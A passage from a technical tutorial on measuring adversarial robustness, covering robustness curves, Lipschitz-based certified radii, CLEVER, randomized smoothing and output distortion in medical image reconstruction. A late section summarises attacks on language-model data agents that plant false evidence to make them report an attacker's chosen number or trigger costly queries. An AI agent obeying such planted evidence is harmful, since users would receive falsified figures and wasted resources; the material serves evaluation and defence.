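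*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed replacing measurements at a single budget with curves. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that single budgets can be misleading. For any two sets of budgets with none in common, they could construct data and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second.

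They found similar reversals in real networks. This table gives success rates over all test images for five small CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity attacks:

| Training method | 1/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60 | 99 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 38 | 68 | 92 |
| Robust loss | 43 | 57 | 73 |
| Large-margin training with adversarial training | 42 | 63 | 84 |
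| Large-margin training for several norms | 54 | 74 | 91 |

Of the four defences, adversarial training gives the best result at a budget of 1/255 and the worst at 8/255. Researchers who tested only one of these budgets could therefore conclude that it is the best defence or the worst, depending on which they chose.

An evaluator can draw the curve from one run of a minimum-norm attack by sorting the distances and counting how many are above each budget. With a fixed-budget attack, the evaluator has to rerun the attack for each budget or search for the smallest successful budget on each image.

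Cinà and colleagues warn that the area under the curve also depends on clean accuracy, so it is not a fair way to compare models whose clean accuracy differs. An image the model already misclassifies adds nothing to the area. A low mean distance can therefore come from ordinary mistakes as well as from fragility.

### Rankings change with the norm

Two classifiers that each take two pixels as input can show why the norm matters. The first computes its score from only one of the pixels. The second adds the two pixels and multiplies the sum by 0.6. On one image, both scores are 0.1 above the point where the label changes.

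An attacker can change the first classifier's label by lowering one pixel by 0.1, which is a distance of 0.1 in both L2 and L-infinity. The attacker can change the second classifier's label by lowering both pixels by 0.083, since 0.6 × (0.083 + 0.083) is about 0.1. That distance is 0.118 in L2 and 0.083 in L-infinity, so the second classifier is more robust than the first in L2 but less robust in L-infinity.

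Risse and colleagues found the same kind of reversal between two trained CIFAR-10 networks. One was more robust at an L-infinity budget of 2/255 and the other at an L2 budget of 0.1, both typical in the literature.

The attack also has to match the norm. Chen and colleagues compared attacks designed for different norms, including the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. These three succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image they tried:

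| Attack | Mean L1 | Mean L2 | Mean L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, set to minimise L1 | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| Carlini–Wagner, for L2 | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| Repeated gradient steps, for L-infinity | 33.3 | 0.680 | 0.018 |

Each attack produces the smallest distortion in its own norm. An evaluator who took L2 distances from the L-infinity attack would get a mean of 0.680, even though the Carlini–Wagner attack can fool the same network at 0.392.

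### Distances or one agreed budget?

To argue for measuring distances, Siedel and colleagues compare two networks, neither of them adversarially trained. One had ordinary training, and the other also trained on randomly altered images. At the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, their robust accuracies were 0 and 1.4 per cent, so they looked almost equally bad. But their mean distances to the nearest adversarial example were 0.0052 and 0.0102, or about 1.3/255 and 2.6/255. The second network was about twice as robust by this measure, a difference that the 8/255 budget was too large to show.

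This difference is useful to someone tracking progress in training methods, but it hardly matters to someone defending a system against an attacker who can change pixels by 8/255, because that attacker can break both networks.

An agreed budget also gives others a definite claim to refute, unlike a mean distance. The mean distance counts robustness even to changes so large that the correct label may have changed too.

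But networks can be tuned to a shared budget. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 on two sets of small greyscale images, and the slope changed at about 0.1. They suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary just past the budget used for testing. They also know of no stated reasons for the standard budgets. They checked 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 reported results at only one budget.

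The best choice is to publish the full curve and mark the agreed budget on it, so that readers can find the success rate at any budget. Carlini and colleagues also recommend the curve, and for attacks with no limit on distortion they suggest the mean or median distance if there is room for only one number. The median is safer when some attacks fail. However, an attacker who can choose which image to alter will pick an easy one, so a defender should pay most attention to the smallest distances, which neither the mean nor the median shows.

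## How does a Lipschitz constant turn a small change into a guarantee?

An attack can show that an adversarial example lies within some distance of an image, but not that none lies closer. Proving that takes a limit on how fast the model's scores can change as the input moves. The *Lipschitz constant*, which takes its name from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903), is such a limit. It is the largest ratio of output change to input change over a region. For a function h that returns a single number, it is the smallest L for which

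|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and y in the region. If L is 4, moving the input by 0.1 cannot change the output by more than 0.4.

A *global* Lipschitz constant applies to every possible input, while a *local* one applies only within a neighbourhood, such as all images within a distance R of one photograph. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be much smaller, because the function may be steepest somewhere far from the photograph.

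### The largest gradient

For a smooth function, the Lipschitz constant over a ball around an image is the size of the largest gradient in that ball. How to measure that size depends on the norm used for the input. Suppose an image has two pixels, and a score rises by 3 for each unit added to one pixel and by 4 for each unit added to the other, so the gradient is (3, 4).

- Under an L-infinity budget of ε, an attacker can move both pixels by ε, so the score changes by up to 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The 7 is the L1 norm of the gradient.
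- Under an L2 budget of ε, the best move is straight along the gradient, which changes the score by √(3² + 4²) × ε = 5ε. The 5 is the gradient's L2 norm.
- Under an L1 budget of ε, the attacker should spend everything on the steeper pixel, which gives 4ε. The 4 is the gradient's L-infinity norm.

The input norm Lp and the gradient norm Lq are *dual norms*, which means that 1/p + 1/q = 1. The choice of pair makes a large difference for images, because the L1 norm of a gradient on a CIFAR-10 picture can be up to √3,072, or about 55, times its L2 norm.

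Many networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so they have kinks where no gradient exists. Weng and colleagues proved that the method still works for these networks if it uses the slope in each direction instead of the gradient.

### Deriving the certified radius

Suppose a classifier labels an image x as class c. Pick any other class j.

1. Let g(x) be the score for c minus the score for j. Class j cannot win while this gap is above zero.
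2. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the gap. A change δ to the image then alters the gap by at most L · ‖δ‖.
3. In the worst case the whole alteration goes against c, so g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖.
4. The right-hand side is above zero whenever ‖δ‖ < g(x) ÷ L.

No change smaller than g/L can therefore make j overtake c. The smallest value of g/L across all classes other than c is a *certified radius*, a distance within which the decision provably cannot change.

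If the gap is 2 and the Lipschitz constant L is 4, the certified radius is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. A change of size 0.3 can lower the gap by at most 1.2, which leaves at least 0.8. A change of size 0.5 might bring it to zero. The certified radius is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, while a successful attack gives an upper bound. If an attack on this image has found an adversarial example at 0.7, the nearest one is between 0.5 and 0.7 away.

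DeepFool also divides a gap by a slope, but it uses the slope at the current image, and the function may be steeper nearby. Dividing by the steepest slope in the region guarantees that no smaller change within that region can close the gap.

A local constant usually gives a larger radius, but the guarantee covers only the region where that constant holds. If the gap's slope never exceeds 2.5 within a distance of 1.0, the radius rises to 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. If that bound is known to hold only within a distance of 0.6, the radius is 0.6.

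Some papers use a Lipschitz constant for the whole list of scores rather than for the gap between the top two. The radius must then allow for the winning score falling while the runner-up rises, which closes the gap faster than either score moves. Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, give the radius as g/(√2 · L) for L2 changes and g/(2L) for L-infinity changes. With a gap g of 2 and a constant L of 4, the radii are about 0.35 and 0.25.

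A wide margin means little without a known Lipschitz constant. The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margins of two networks around the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but this falls to zero within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the formula corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

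### Why the constant is hard to find

The simplest way to bound a network's Lipschitz constant is to multiply the constants of its layers. If one layer stretches differences at most threefold and the next at most fivefold, the two together stretch them at most fifteenfold. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix, and its L2 constant is the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers, so its constant is 1.

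The product is always valid but can be far too high, because consecutive layers may stretch different directions the most. For example, if one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of the constants is 100. But each number is multiplied by 10 only once, so the true constant is 10 and the product gives a radius ten times too small. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) analysed an idealised network in which each layer has one dominant direction and those directions are random. Each pair of neighbouring layers then inflates the product by a factor of about π, so for five linear layers the product is about 100 times too high.

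Overestimating L shrinks the radius but leaves the guarantee true, while underestimating it gives a radius that may contain adversarial examples.

Scaman and Virmaux also proved that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can do it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. For three-layer ReLU networks, even getting within any fixed factor of the true constant is NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025). *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always get within a factor of 22/21, or about 5 per cent, even for deep networks that take a single number as input. Each stage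 of such a network can fold the line of inputs in half, so n stages can create 2^n separate pieces, any of which might be the steepest.

These results concern the worst case. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) presents a method that finds exact local constants for the L1 and L-infinity norms. It uses mixed-integer programming, a technique for optimisation problems with yes-or-no choices, and is unlikely to be fast on every network.

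### CLEVER: estimating the constant by sampling

Weng and colleagues proposed estimating the local constant instead. Their score, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), needs no attack. For one image and one wrong class, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, compute the gradient of the score gap at each, and keep the largest gradient norm.
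2. Do this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 gradients.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima and take its upper end point as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the gap by the estimate, and cap the result at 5.

The fitting step is needed because the steepest point in a sample is almost certainly less steep than the steepest point in the ball. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the maxima of large samples can converge to only three families of distributions. The reverse Weibull is the family with a finite upper limit, so it suits a bounded gradient.

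In statistical tests, the distribution fit the observed maxima well for nearly all images, but every sample could still have missed a small, steep region. Random points also tend to fall far from the image, because nearly all the volume of an L2 ball with 3,072 dimensions is close to its surface. Almost every random point lies more than 4.9 from the image, while attacks on one of the CIFAR-10 networks found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.195.

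Weng and colleagues compared the score with the results of attacks on 11 networks. The average score was usually below the average distance that the attacks found, as a lower bound should be, but not always:

| Network and target label | Mean L2 distance found by the Carlini–Wagner attack | Mean CLEVER score |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, seven layers, any wrong label | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3, least likely label | 0.628 | 0.524 |
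| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer, runner-up label | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| Handwritten digits, capped ReLU, least likely label | 2.349 | 3.312 |

A true lower bound can never exceed the distance to an adversarial example that has already been found. In the last two rows, even the average score exceeds the average distance. For Inception-v3 the average score is below the average distance, but the score was too high on 25 per cent of images when the target was the least likely label, and on 15 per cent when it was the runner-up. Weng and colleagues say the excess was fairly small in these cases. On the other two ImageNet networks, the L2 score was too high for at most 4 per cent of images.

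With L-infinity distances, the score never exceeded the attack's distance on the ImageNet networks, but it was often much lower. For Inception-v3 and the least likely label, the score averaged 0.002, while an attack found examples at 0.011.

### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound", and that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate robustness just as it makes attacks fail. His example puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network. The function rounds every pixel up to one of 255 levels, which hardly changes the network's input. But the function is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at practically every random point. CLEVER would treat the network as constant and give it the highest possible score.

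A staircase with true jumps has no Lipschitz constant, and CLEVER is only meant for functions that have one. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a short, steep ramp. The function then has a very large constant, and dividing the gap by that constant would give a correct but tiny radius. If the ramps are narrow enough, though, random samples almost never land on one, so the estimate of L is wrong even though the theorem still holds.

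He added that rounding inside a computer can flatten gradients without anyone intending it, and that CLEVER cannot detect this. Someone who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know how it processes its inputs. Designers can therefore skip the staircase when computing gradients, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did when attacking defences that used noise filters. CLEVER also uses logits, so the inflated logits of defensive distillation do not make its gradients vanish. Weng, Zhang and colleagues tested the remedy on 100 ImageNet pictures with two steps that mask gradients, cutting each colour value from eight bits to three and applying JPEG compression. Neither step made the network look more robust. For the runner-up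 label, the average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

The reply deals with the staircase, but Goodfellow had already granted that a user who knows about the masking may be able to remove it. The reply does not help a user who is unaware of the masking, and the CLEVER score is still an estimate. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, state that it "is not a certified local radius", and Chen was one of CLEVER's designers. The score can give a quick indication of robustness, but it should not be reported as a guarantee.

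### Networks built to a fixed constant

Designers can limit a network's Lipschitz constant in advance instead of measuring it after training. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The certified L2 radius is then the margin divided by √2, and computing it takes a single run of the network.

The usual building block is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. Because it stretches every direction by a factor of exactly 1, misaligned layers are no longer a problem. Designers can make the matrices approximately orthogonal by adding a penalty during training. To make them exactly orthogonal, they can compute each matrix from unrestricted numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result, or change the training algorithm so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. This approach does not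 work for the self-attention layers of transformers because they have no global Lipschitz constant.

The network must also learn wide margins, or its certificates, though valid, will cover only tiny changes to the input. For example, certifying an L2 distance of 36/255 requires a margin of at least √2 × 36/255, or about 0.2. Training therefore penalises the network whenever the margin for the correct class is smaller than the target radius requires.

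The guarantee also depends on the software. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined the program released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which presented a well-known method of this type. They trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next. This hardly affects the true constant, but it triggered a bug that made the computed constant far too small. The program reported 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images as correctly classified and certified at an L2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images.

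They also point out a flaw in how programs often compute a matrix's largest stretch. Power iteration approaches the answer from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and therefore too large a radius. Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement that bounds the constant from above, and had a computer check the proof that its code is correct.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can provide a guarantee for almost any classifier, however steep. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If p is the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, and p is above one half, the certified L2 radius is

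R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. With p = 0.99 it is 1.16.

The formula works because moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the vote cannot change much. Brau and colleagues show that this is the same argument that gives g/L. After smoothing, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the original classifier was like. The label is safe while p is above one half, which is when Φ⁻¹(p) is above zero. The gap is therefore Φ⁻¹(p), and dividing it by 1/σ gives the radius.

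Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so evaluators estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit on p. According to *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, tests usually accept about a 0.1 per cent chance of a false certificate. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the limit at that level is 0.99993, which caps the radius at about 1.9 when σ is 0.5. More noise allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify.

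Sampling is also slow. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images, with up to 100,000 samples each, takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so anyone who wants it must sample when using the classifier as well as when testing it.

### How much can researchers certify?

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the stated radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies under L2 so far for networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant. The table compares its CIFAR-10 results with those of BRONet, a leading design from 2025. Both networks also trained on artificially generated images. The second column gives each L2 radius divided by √3,072, which is the largest L-infinity budget that fits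 entirely inside that radius.

| L2 radius | L-infinity budget it covers | BRONet, 2025 (%) | LipNeXt, 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean accuracy) | 0 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| 36/255 | 0.65/255 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| 72/255 | 1.3/255 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| 108/255 | 1.9/255 | 54.5 | 55.8 |

On ImageNet, LipNeXt reached a certified accuracy of 41.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255. A second version, trained for a radius of 1, reached 22.4 per cent at that radius, but its clean accuracy was 41.0 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent for the first. Brau and colleagues caution that LipNeXt trains with low-precision arithmetic, so the reliability of its constant depends on the rounding throughout the process.

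The 81.7 per cent is higher than the best robust accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, about 74 to 75 per cent, but it covers much smaller changes overall. It applies within an L2 radius of 36/255, while the attacks had an L-infinity budget of 8/255. If pixel values move in whole steps, an attacker within the 36/255 radius could change at most 1,296 of the image's 3,072 numbers, by one step each. Even the 108/255 radius is less than a quarter of the largest L2 distance that the 8/255 budget allows, though it also includes some changes that the budget forbids, such as moving a single number by 108 steps.

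RobustBench's five-layer network has a provable accuracy of 32.24 per cent at a budget of 8/255, less than half the accuracy that the best networks achieve under attack at the same budget. Some of this difference may reflect the limits of proofs, since an adversarially trained network may be very robust even if no one can prove it.

Smoothing can produce much higher figures in other norms. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5. This figure is not comparable with the L2 proofs, for two reasons. An L1 radius allows fewer changes than an L2 radius of the same size. The method also speeds up certification by treating the network as linear around each image, so the figure depends on how accurate that approximation is.

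A certificate proves that the decision stays constant within the radius, but not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues note, a model that is confidently wrong about an image will be certified to stay wrong on nearby images. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because test images are correctly labeled, but images in everyday use are not labeled. The program that always answers "cat" has a Lipschitz constant of zero and an unlimited certified radius. A decision that starts out correct can also become wrong within the radius. Researchers have altered handwritten digits so that people read a different digit while a certified model provably kept its answer.

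## When is the change in the output itself the thing to measure?

A certified radius concerns only changes of label, but many models don't output labels. They return a price, a medical scan, a list of numbers that represents a picture, or a paragraph of text. These outputs can be slightly or badly wrong, so output distortion is the natural measure for such models.

### Largest, average and relative change

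For a model h, an input x and a perturbation budget ε, the largest output distortion is

D(x, ε) = the largest ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

An evaluator can also average the output change over random δ, which may give a very different result from the maximum. Suppose a model adds up 100 numbers, and each may move up or down by 0.01. An attacker would move them all the same way, which changes the output by 1.0, the maximum. Ordinary noise moves each number in a random direction, which changes the output by about 0.08 on average. For a deep network, an attack has to search for the maximum and may not find it, so the change it produces is only a lower bound on D.

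Dividing the output change by the input change gives a ratio, ‖h(x + δ) − h(x)‖ ÷ ‖δ‖. The largest such ratio between any two inputs in a region is the Lipschitz constant there. The ratio makes tests with different budgets easier to compare, but it depends on the units. A model that gives prices in pence has a ratio 100 times that of the same model in pounds. A high ratio may be harmless, for instance if an input change of 0.001 moves a price by a hundredth of a penny.

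### Tiny changes to medical scans

An MRI scanner measures how strongly wave-like patterns of different fineness are present in an image of the body, and a program reconstructs the image from those measurements. The scanner records y = Ax, where x is the true image and A describes the measuring process. To save time, scanners often take far fewer measurements than the image has pixels. Classical programs fill in the missing information by assuming that images are simple in some way, such as having few edges, while neural networks learn from earlier scans what to fill in.

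Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, tested six such networks, four for MRI and two for CT. They looked for a small change r to the image that would greatly alter the network's reconstruction f(y). Their preprint, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), gives the quantity that the search tries to make as large as possible:

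Q(r) = ½‖f(y + Ar) − f(y)‖² − (λ/2)‖r‖²

Q increases with output distortion and decreases with input distortion, and λ sets the weight on input distortion. The search starts from a random r and repeatedly follows the gradient of Q uphill. Stopping it early gives a smaller change.

Three changes of increasing size, all nearly invisible in the original image, had very different effects on Deep MRI, a network for heart scans. The largest made the reconstruction almost unrecognisable, so a doctor would know to reject it. The smallest produced a false detail that a doctor could easily take for real anatomy, so the smaller output distortion was more dangerous. Adding random noise a quarter as large as the smallest change did not remove the false detail.

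Researchers tested AUTOMAP, a network that reconstructs brain scans from measurements, by adding a small heart symbol to an image and then altering the measurements. As the alterations grew, the heart faded from the reconstruction and finally disappeared. Two other networks also produced serious artefacts. A classical method still produced good images from the same altered inputs.

Antun and colleagues also added card symbols and the words "CAN U SEE IT" to the images to test whether the networks would show small details that were really there. In this test the output should change, so low output distortion means failure. One CT network, whose training images contained only ellipses, removed every symbol and letter. Deep MRI showed them clearly, despite its weakness to tiny changes. Networks that did very well on one of these two tests tended to do very badly on the other.

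In a third test, three of the networks produced worse images when they received more measurements than they had trained with.

The study shows that harmful changes exist, but not how often they occur in a hospital. Antun and colleagues say that the artefacts may be rare, and that finding out would require large statistical tests of each network.

### Stability against accuracy

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, explain why an accurate network may have to be unstable. Their argument is short:

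1. Take two images, x and x′, whose measurements differ by at most a small amount η.
2. Suppose the network reconstructs both images to within η.
3. The two reconstructions must then be at least ‖x − x′‖ − 2η apart.
4. A change of at most η in the measurements therefore moves the output by at least that much, so the ratio of output change to input change is at least (‖x − x′‖ − 2η) ÷ η.

In their example, x is a scan and x′ is the same scan with a small tumour. The images are 0.4 apart, but the measurements differ by only 0.0056, because the scanner records mostly coarse patterns and the tumour is a fine detail. A network that reconstructs both images to within 0.0056 must have a ratio of at least 70. Gottschling and colleagues trained a network on the two images, then used tiny changes to the measurements to make it add the tumour to the healthy scan and remove it from the other. The classical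 method was stable, but it did not show the tumour at all.

Such pairs of images are easy to find. A 256 × 256 scan has 65,536 pixel values. If the scanner takes a quarter as many measurements, the image can change in 49,152 independent directions without affecting them. Forcing the network's output to agree with the measurements does not help, because the scans with and without the tumour agree with them almost equally well.

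Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached a more favourable conclusion about networks. They trained more than 25 networks and searched for the measurement noise, up to a fixed L2 norm, that caused the largest error. They also attacked total-variation minimisation, a classical method with a proven error limit under suitable conditions. In every setting they tried, some of the networks were at least as robust as the classical method. Networks trained on noiseless measurements could be unstable, but adding random noise during training was an effective remedy.

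Genzel and colleagues criticise the earlier experiments for attacking only the networks and for showing pictures instead of measuring errors. The first criticism is important because a classical method that withstands changes designed to fool a network may still fail against changes designed to fool that method. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI*, a review, describes a study by Darestani and colleagues in which classical methods were also sensitive and the networks were more robust.

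The two sets of results are compatible. Genzel and colleagues do not claim that every network is stable, and the theorem applies only to networks that distinguish between images whose measurements are nearly the same. Ordinary training with noise may discourage networks from doing this. But no training method can reliably recover a detail that the measurements barely register. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, another review, warns that the risk of invented or missing details rises as scanners take fewer measurements.

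Genzel's group measured the error, which is the distance from the reconstruction to the true image. Output distortion is the distance between the reconstructions before and after the attack. A program that always returned the same average brain scan would have no output distortion but would be useless, so the error is the better measure when the true image is available.

The evaluator must choose a distance that reflects what matters in the output. *Robustness and Exploration of Variational and Machine Learning Approaches to Inverse Problems* (2024) describes an attack on a classical method that caused a noticeable L2 change in the reconstructed signal but left every jump in place and in the right direction. If the user only needs to know where the jumps are, the L2 distance overstates the damage.

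### Changes in an embedding

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network produces to represent a picture or text, so that similar items get similar lists. Image search and copy detection compare embeddings. DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look, defines the distance between them as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 0 for identical images.

*LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) changed 500 ImageNet pictures by an L2 distance of up to 1.0 each, searching for the changes that moved the embeddings furthest. The average DreamSim distance between a picture and its altered copy was 0.6, a distance that can also separate pictures of quite different things.

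They also built a replacement, LipSim, from a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1. In the same test, LipSim's distance stayed close to zero. The next table shows how often each measure agreed with people about which of two pictures looked more like a third, when an attacker could alter the third picture.

| L2 budget | DreamSim (%) | LipSim (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2 | 85.6 |
| 0.5 | 46.3 | 82.9 |
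| 1.0 | 16.7 | 79.8 |
| 2.0 | 0.9 | 72.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.9 | 61.8 |

LipSim is about ten points less accurate on unaltered pictures but keeps most of its accuracy under attack. Its guarantee is much weaker than its measured performance. An input change of 1.0 can move a LipSim embedding by at most 1.0. All the embeddings have length 1, so the distance between the picture and its altered copy is half the square of that movement, or at most 0.5. This barely rules out the average shift of 0.6 measured for DreamSim.

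### Why a classifier's scores are different

A classifier's output distortion depends on the scale of its logits, which doesn't affect its decisions. The cat picture from earlier had logits of 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and −2.0 for "truck". If we multiply every logit by 10, this picture gets 41, 38 and −20. The network still gives every image the same label, so every attack succeeds or fails as before. But any change to the input now moves the logits ten times as far, so the output distortion and the Lipschitz constant L are both ten times larger. The margin g is also ten times larger, so the certified radius g/L stays the same.

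Converting logits to probabilities does not solve the problem. The multiplication raises the probability of "cat" from 57.4 to 95.3 per cent. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, describe a classifier with 1,000 classes, 999 of which have a logit of 0. If the remaining class's logit drops from 10 to 3.8, its probability falls from 95.7 to 4.3 per cent, but the label stays the same because 3.8 is still the highest logit.

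In the cat picture, by contrast, lowering "cat" by 0.2 and raising "dog" by 0.2 is enough to change the label. An evaluator who uses score changes should therefore divide the fall in the margin by the original margin. The label changes when this fraction passes 1, whatever the scale of the logits.

A program that always answers "cat" has an output distortion of zero, so output distortion, like success rate, needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy.

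### Loss sensitivity

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a measure of this kind called *loss sensitivity*. Nicolae and colleagues define it as

LS = (1 ÷ n) × Σ ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂, summed over n test images

where L is the loss, yᵢ is the correct label of image xᵢ, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A lower value is supposed to mean a smoother model. The measure needs no attack and only one gradient per image, so it is cheap.

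The toolbox's guide misleadingly presents loss sensitivity as an estimate of the Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere in a region, while loss sensitivity is the average slope at the test images. Woods and colleagues object to CLEVER because sampling gradients gives no guarantee about the points between the samples. The objection applies more strongly to loss sensitivity, which uses only one sample per image. The formula also uses the gradient of the loss, not the gradients of the logits as the guide says.

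That difference matters when the logits change scale. Suppose the margin between "cat" and "dog" in the cat picture has a slope of 1. The slope of the loss is then roughly the probability of "dog" times the factor by which the logits were multiplied:

| Logits multiplied by | Probability of "dog" | Slope of the logit margin | Slope of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.047 | 10 | 0.47 |
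| 100 | about 10⁻¹³ | 100 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

When the logits are multiplied by 100, the loss looks almost flat, which is the gradient masking seen in defensive distillation. If the correct label were "dog", the network would be confidently wrong, and the slope of the loss would be about 100. Scaling the logits can therefore raise or lower loss sensitivity without changing any decision. The measure is best used to compare versions of one model whose logits have a similar scale.

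### Success rate as distance with a cutoff

Attack success rate is a kind of output distortion. If the distance between two labels is 0 when they are the same and 1 when they differ, the attack success rate is the average output distortion over the images the classifier got right before the attack. Any change of label counts as a success, but with other outputs someone has to decide how large a change is enough.

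Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, had to make that decision for data agents, which are systems that use a language model to answer questions by querying databases and running code. Some of their attacks try to make the agent report a particular false number. The measure is

relative error = |reported number − attacker's target| ÷ attacker's target

The attack succeeds if the answer's relative error, measured against the attacker's target, is at most 10 per cent. Unlike with output distortion, a small value means that the attacker got what they wanted. The target also has to be far from the true figure. If the true figure were 100 and the target 108, an agent that ignored the attack and answered 100 would have a relative error of 7.4 per cent, and the attack would count as a success.

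Other attacks are meant to waste resources. Wang and colleagues divide the time an attacked request takes by the time a normal one takes, do the same for tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes), and use the larger ratio. The usual cutoff is a ratio of 5, but they also report others, and the results for two of the agents, LAMBDA and DeepAnalyze, show how much the choice matters. One attack makes the agent pursue many pointless lines of investigation, and the other triggers database queries that require a lot of computation. Each figure comes from 25 attempts.

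| Cutoff (times normal cost) | LAMBDA, pointless investigations (%) | LAMBDA, expensive queries (%) | DeepAnalyze, expensive queries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | 56 | 84 |
| 5 | 48 | 36 | 60 |
| 10 | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| 20 | 20 | 32 | 20 |

The first attack's success rate against LAMBDA can be 96 or 20 per cent, depending on the cutoff for success, with no change in LAMBDA's behaviour. For computationally heavy queries, DeepAnalyze looks more vulnerable at a cutoff of 5 and LAMBDA at a cutoff of 20. LAMBDA cannot cancel a query once it has started, and eight of its runs went past the 30-minute limit. The reversal at 20 is weak evidence about which agent is more vulnerable, because there were few attempts and the difference is only eight cases against five.

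Some results hardly depend on the cutoff. One attack with false evidence brought DeepAnalyze's output within 1 per cent of the attacker's number every time, so any sensible cutoff gives a success rate of 100 per cent. An evaluator can show how much a result depends on the cutoff by plotting success rate against it, as a robustness curve plots accuracy against the budget.

A third agent in the study, DataInterpreter, is a real counterpart to the classifier that always answers "cat". Attacks using false numbers succeeded against it 0 to 8 per cent of the time at the usual cutoff. The rates were low mainly because the agent often failed to connect to the database, so it read no evidence and reported 0. That answer has a relative error of 100 per cent and counts as a failed attack.

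### Reworded prompts

Output distortion can also show whether a language model gives consistent answers when someone rewords or reformats a question. The evaluator writes several versions of a prompt that ought to get the same answer, runs them all, and compares the outputs. For multiple-choice questions, the share of answers that change is enough. For free text, the evaluator needs a distance between texts, and each common choice has a weakness:

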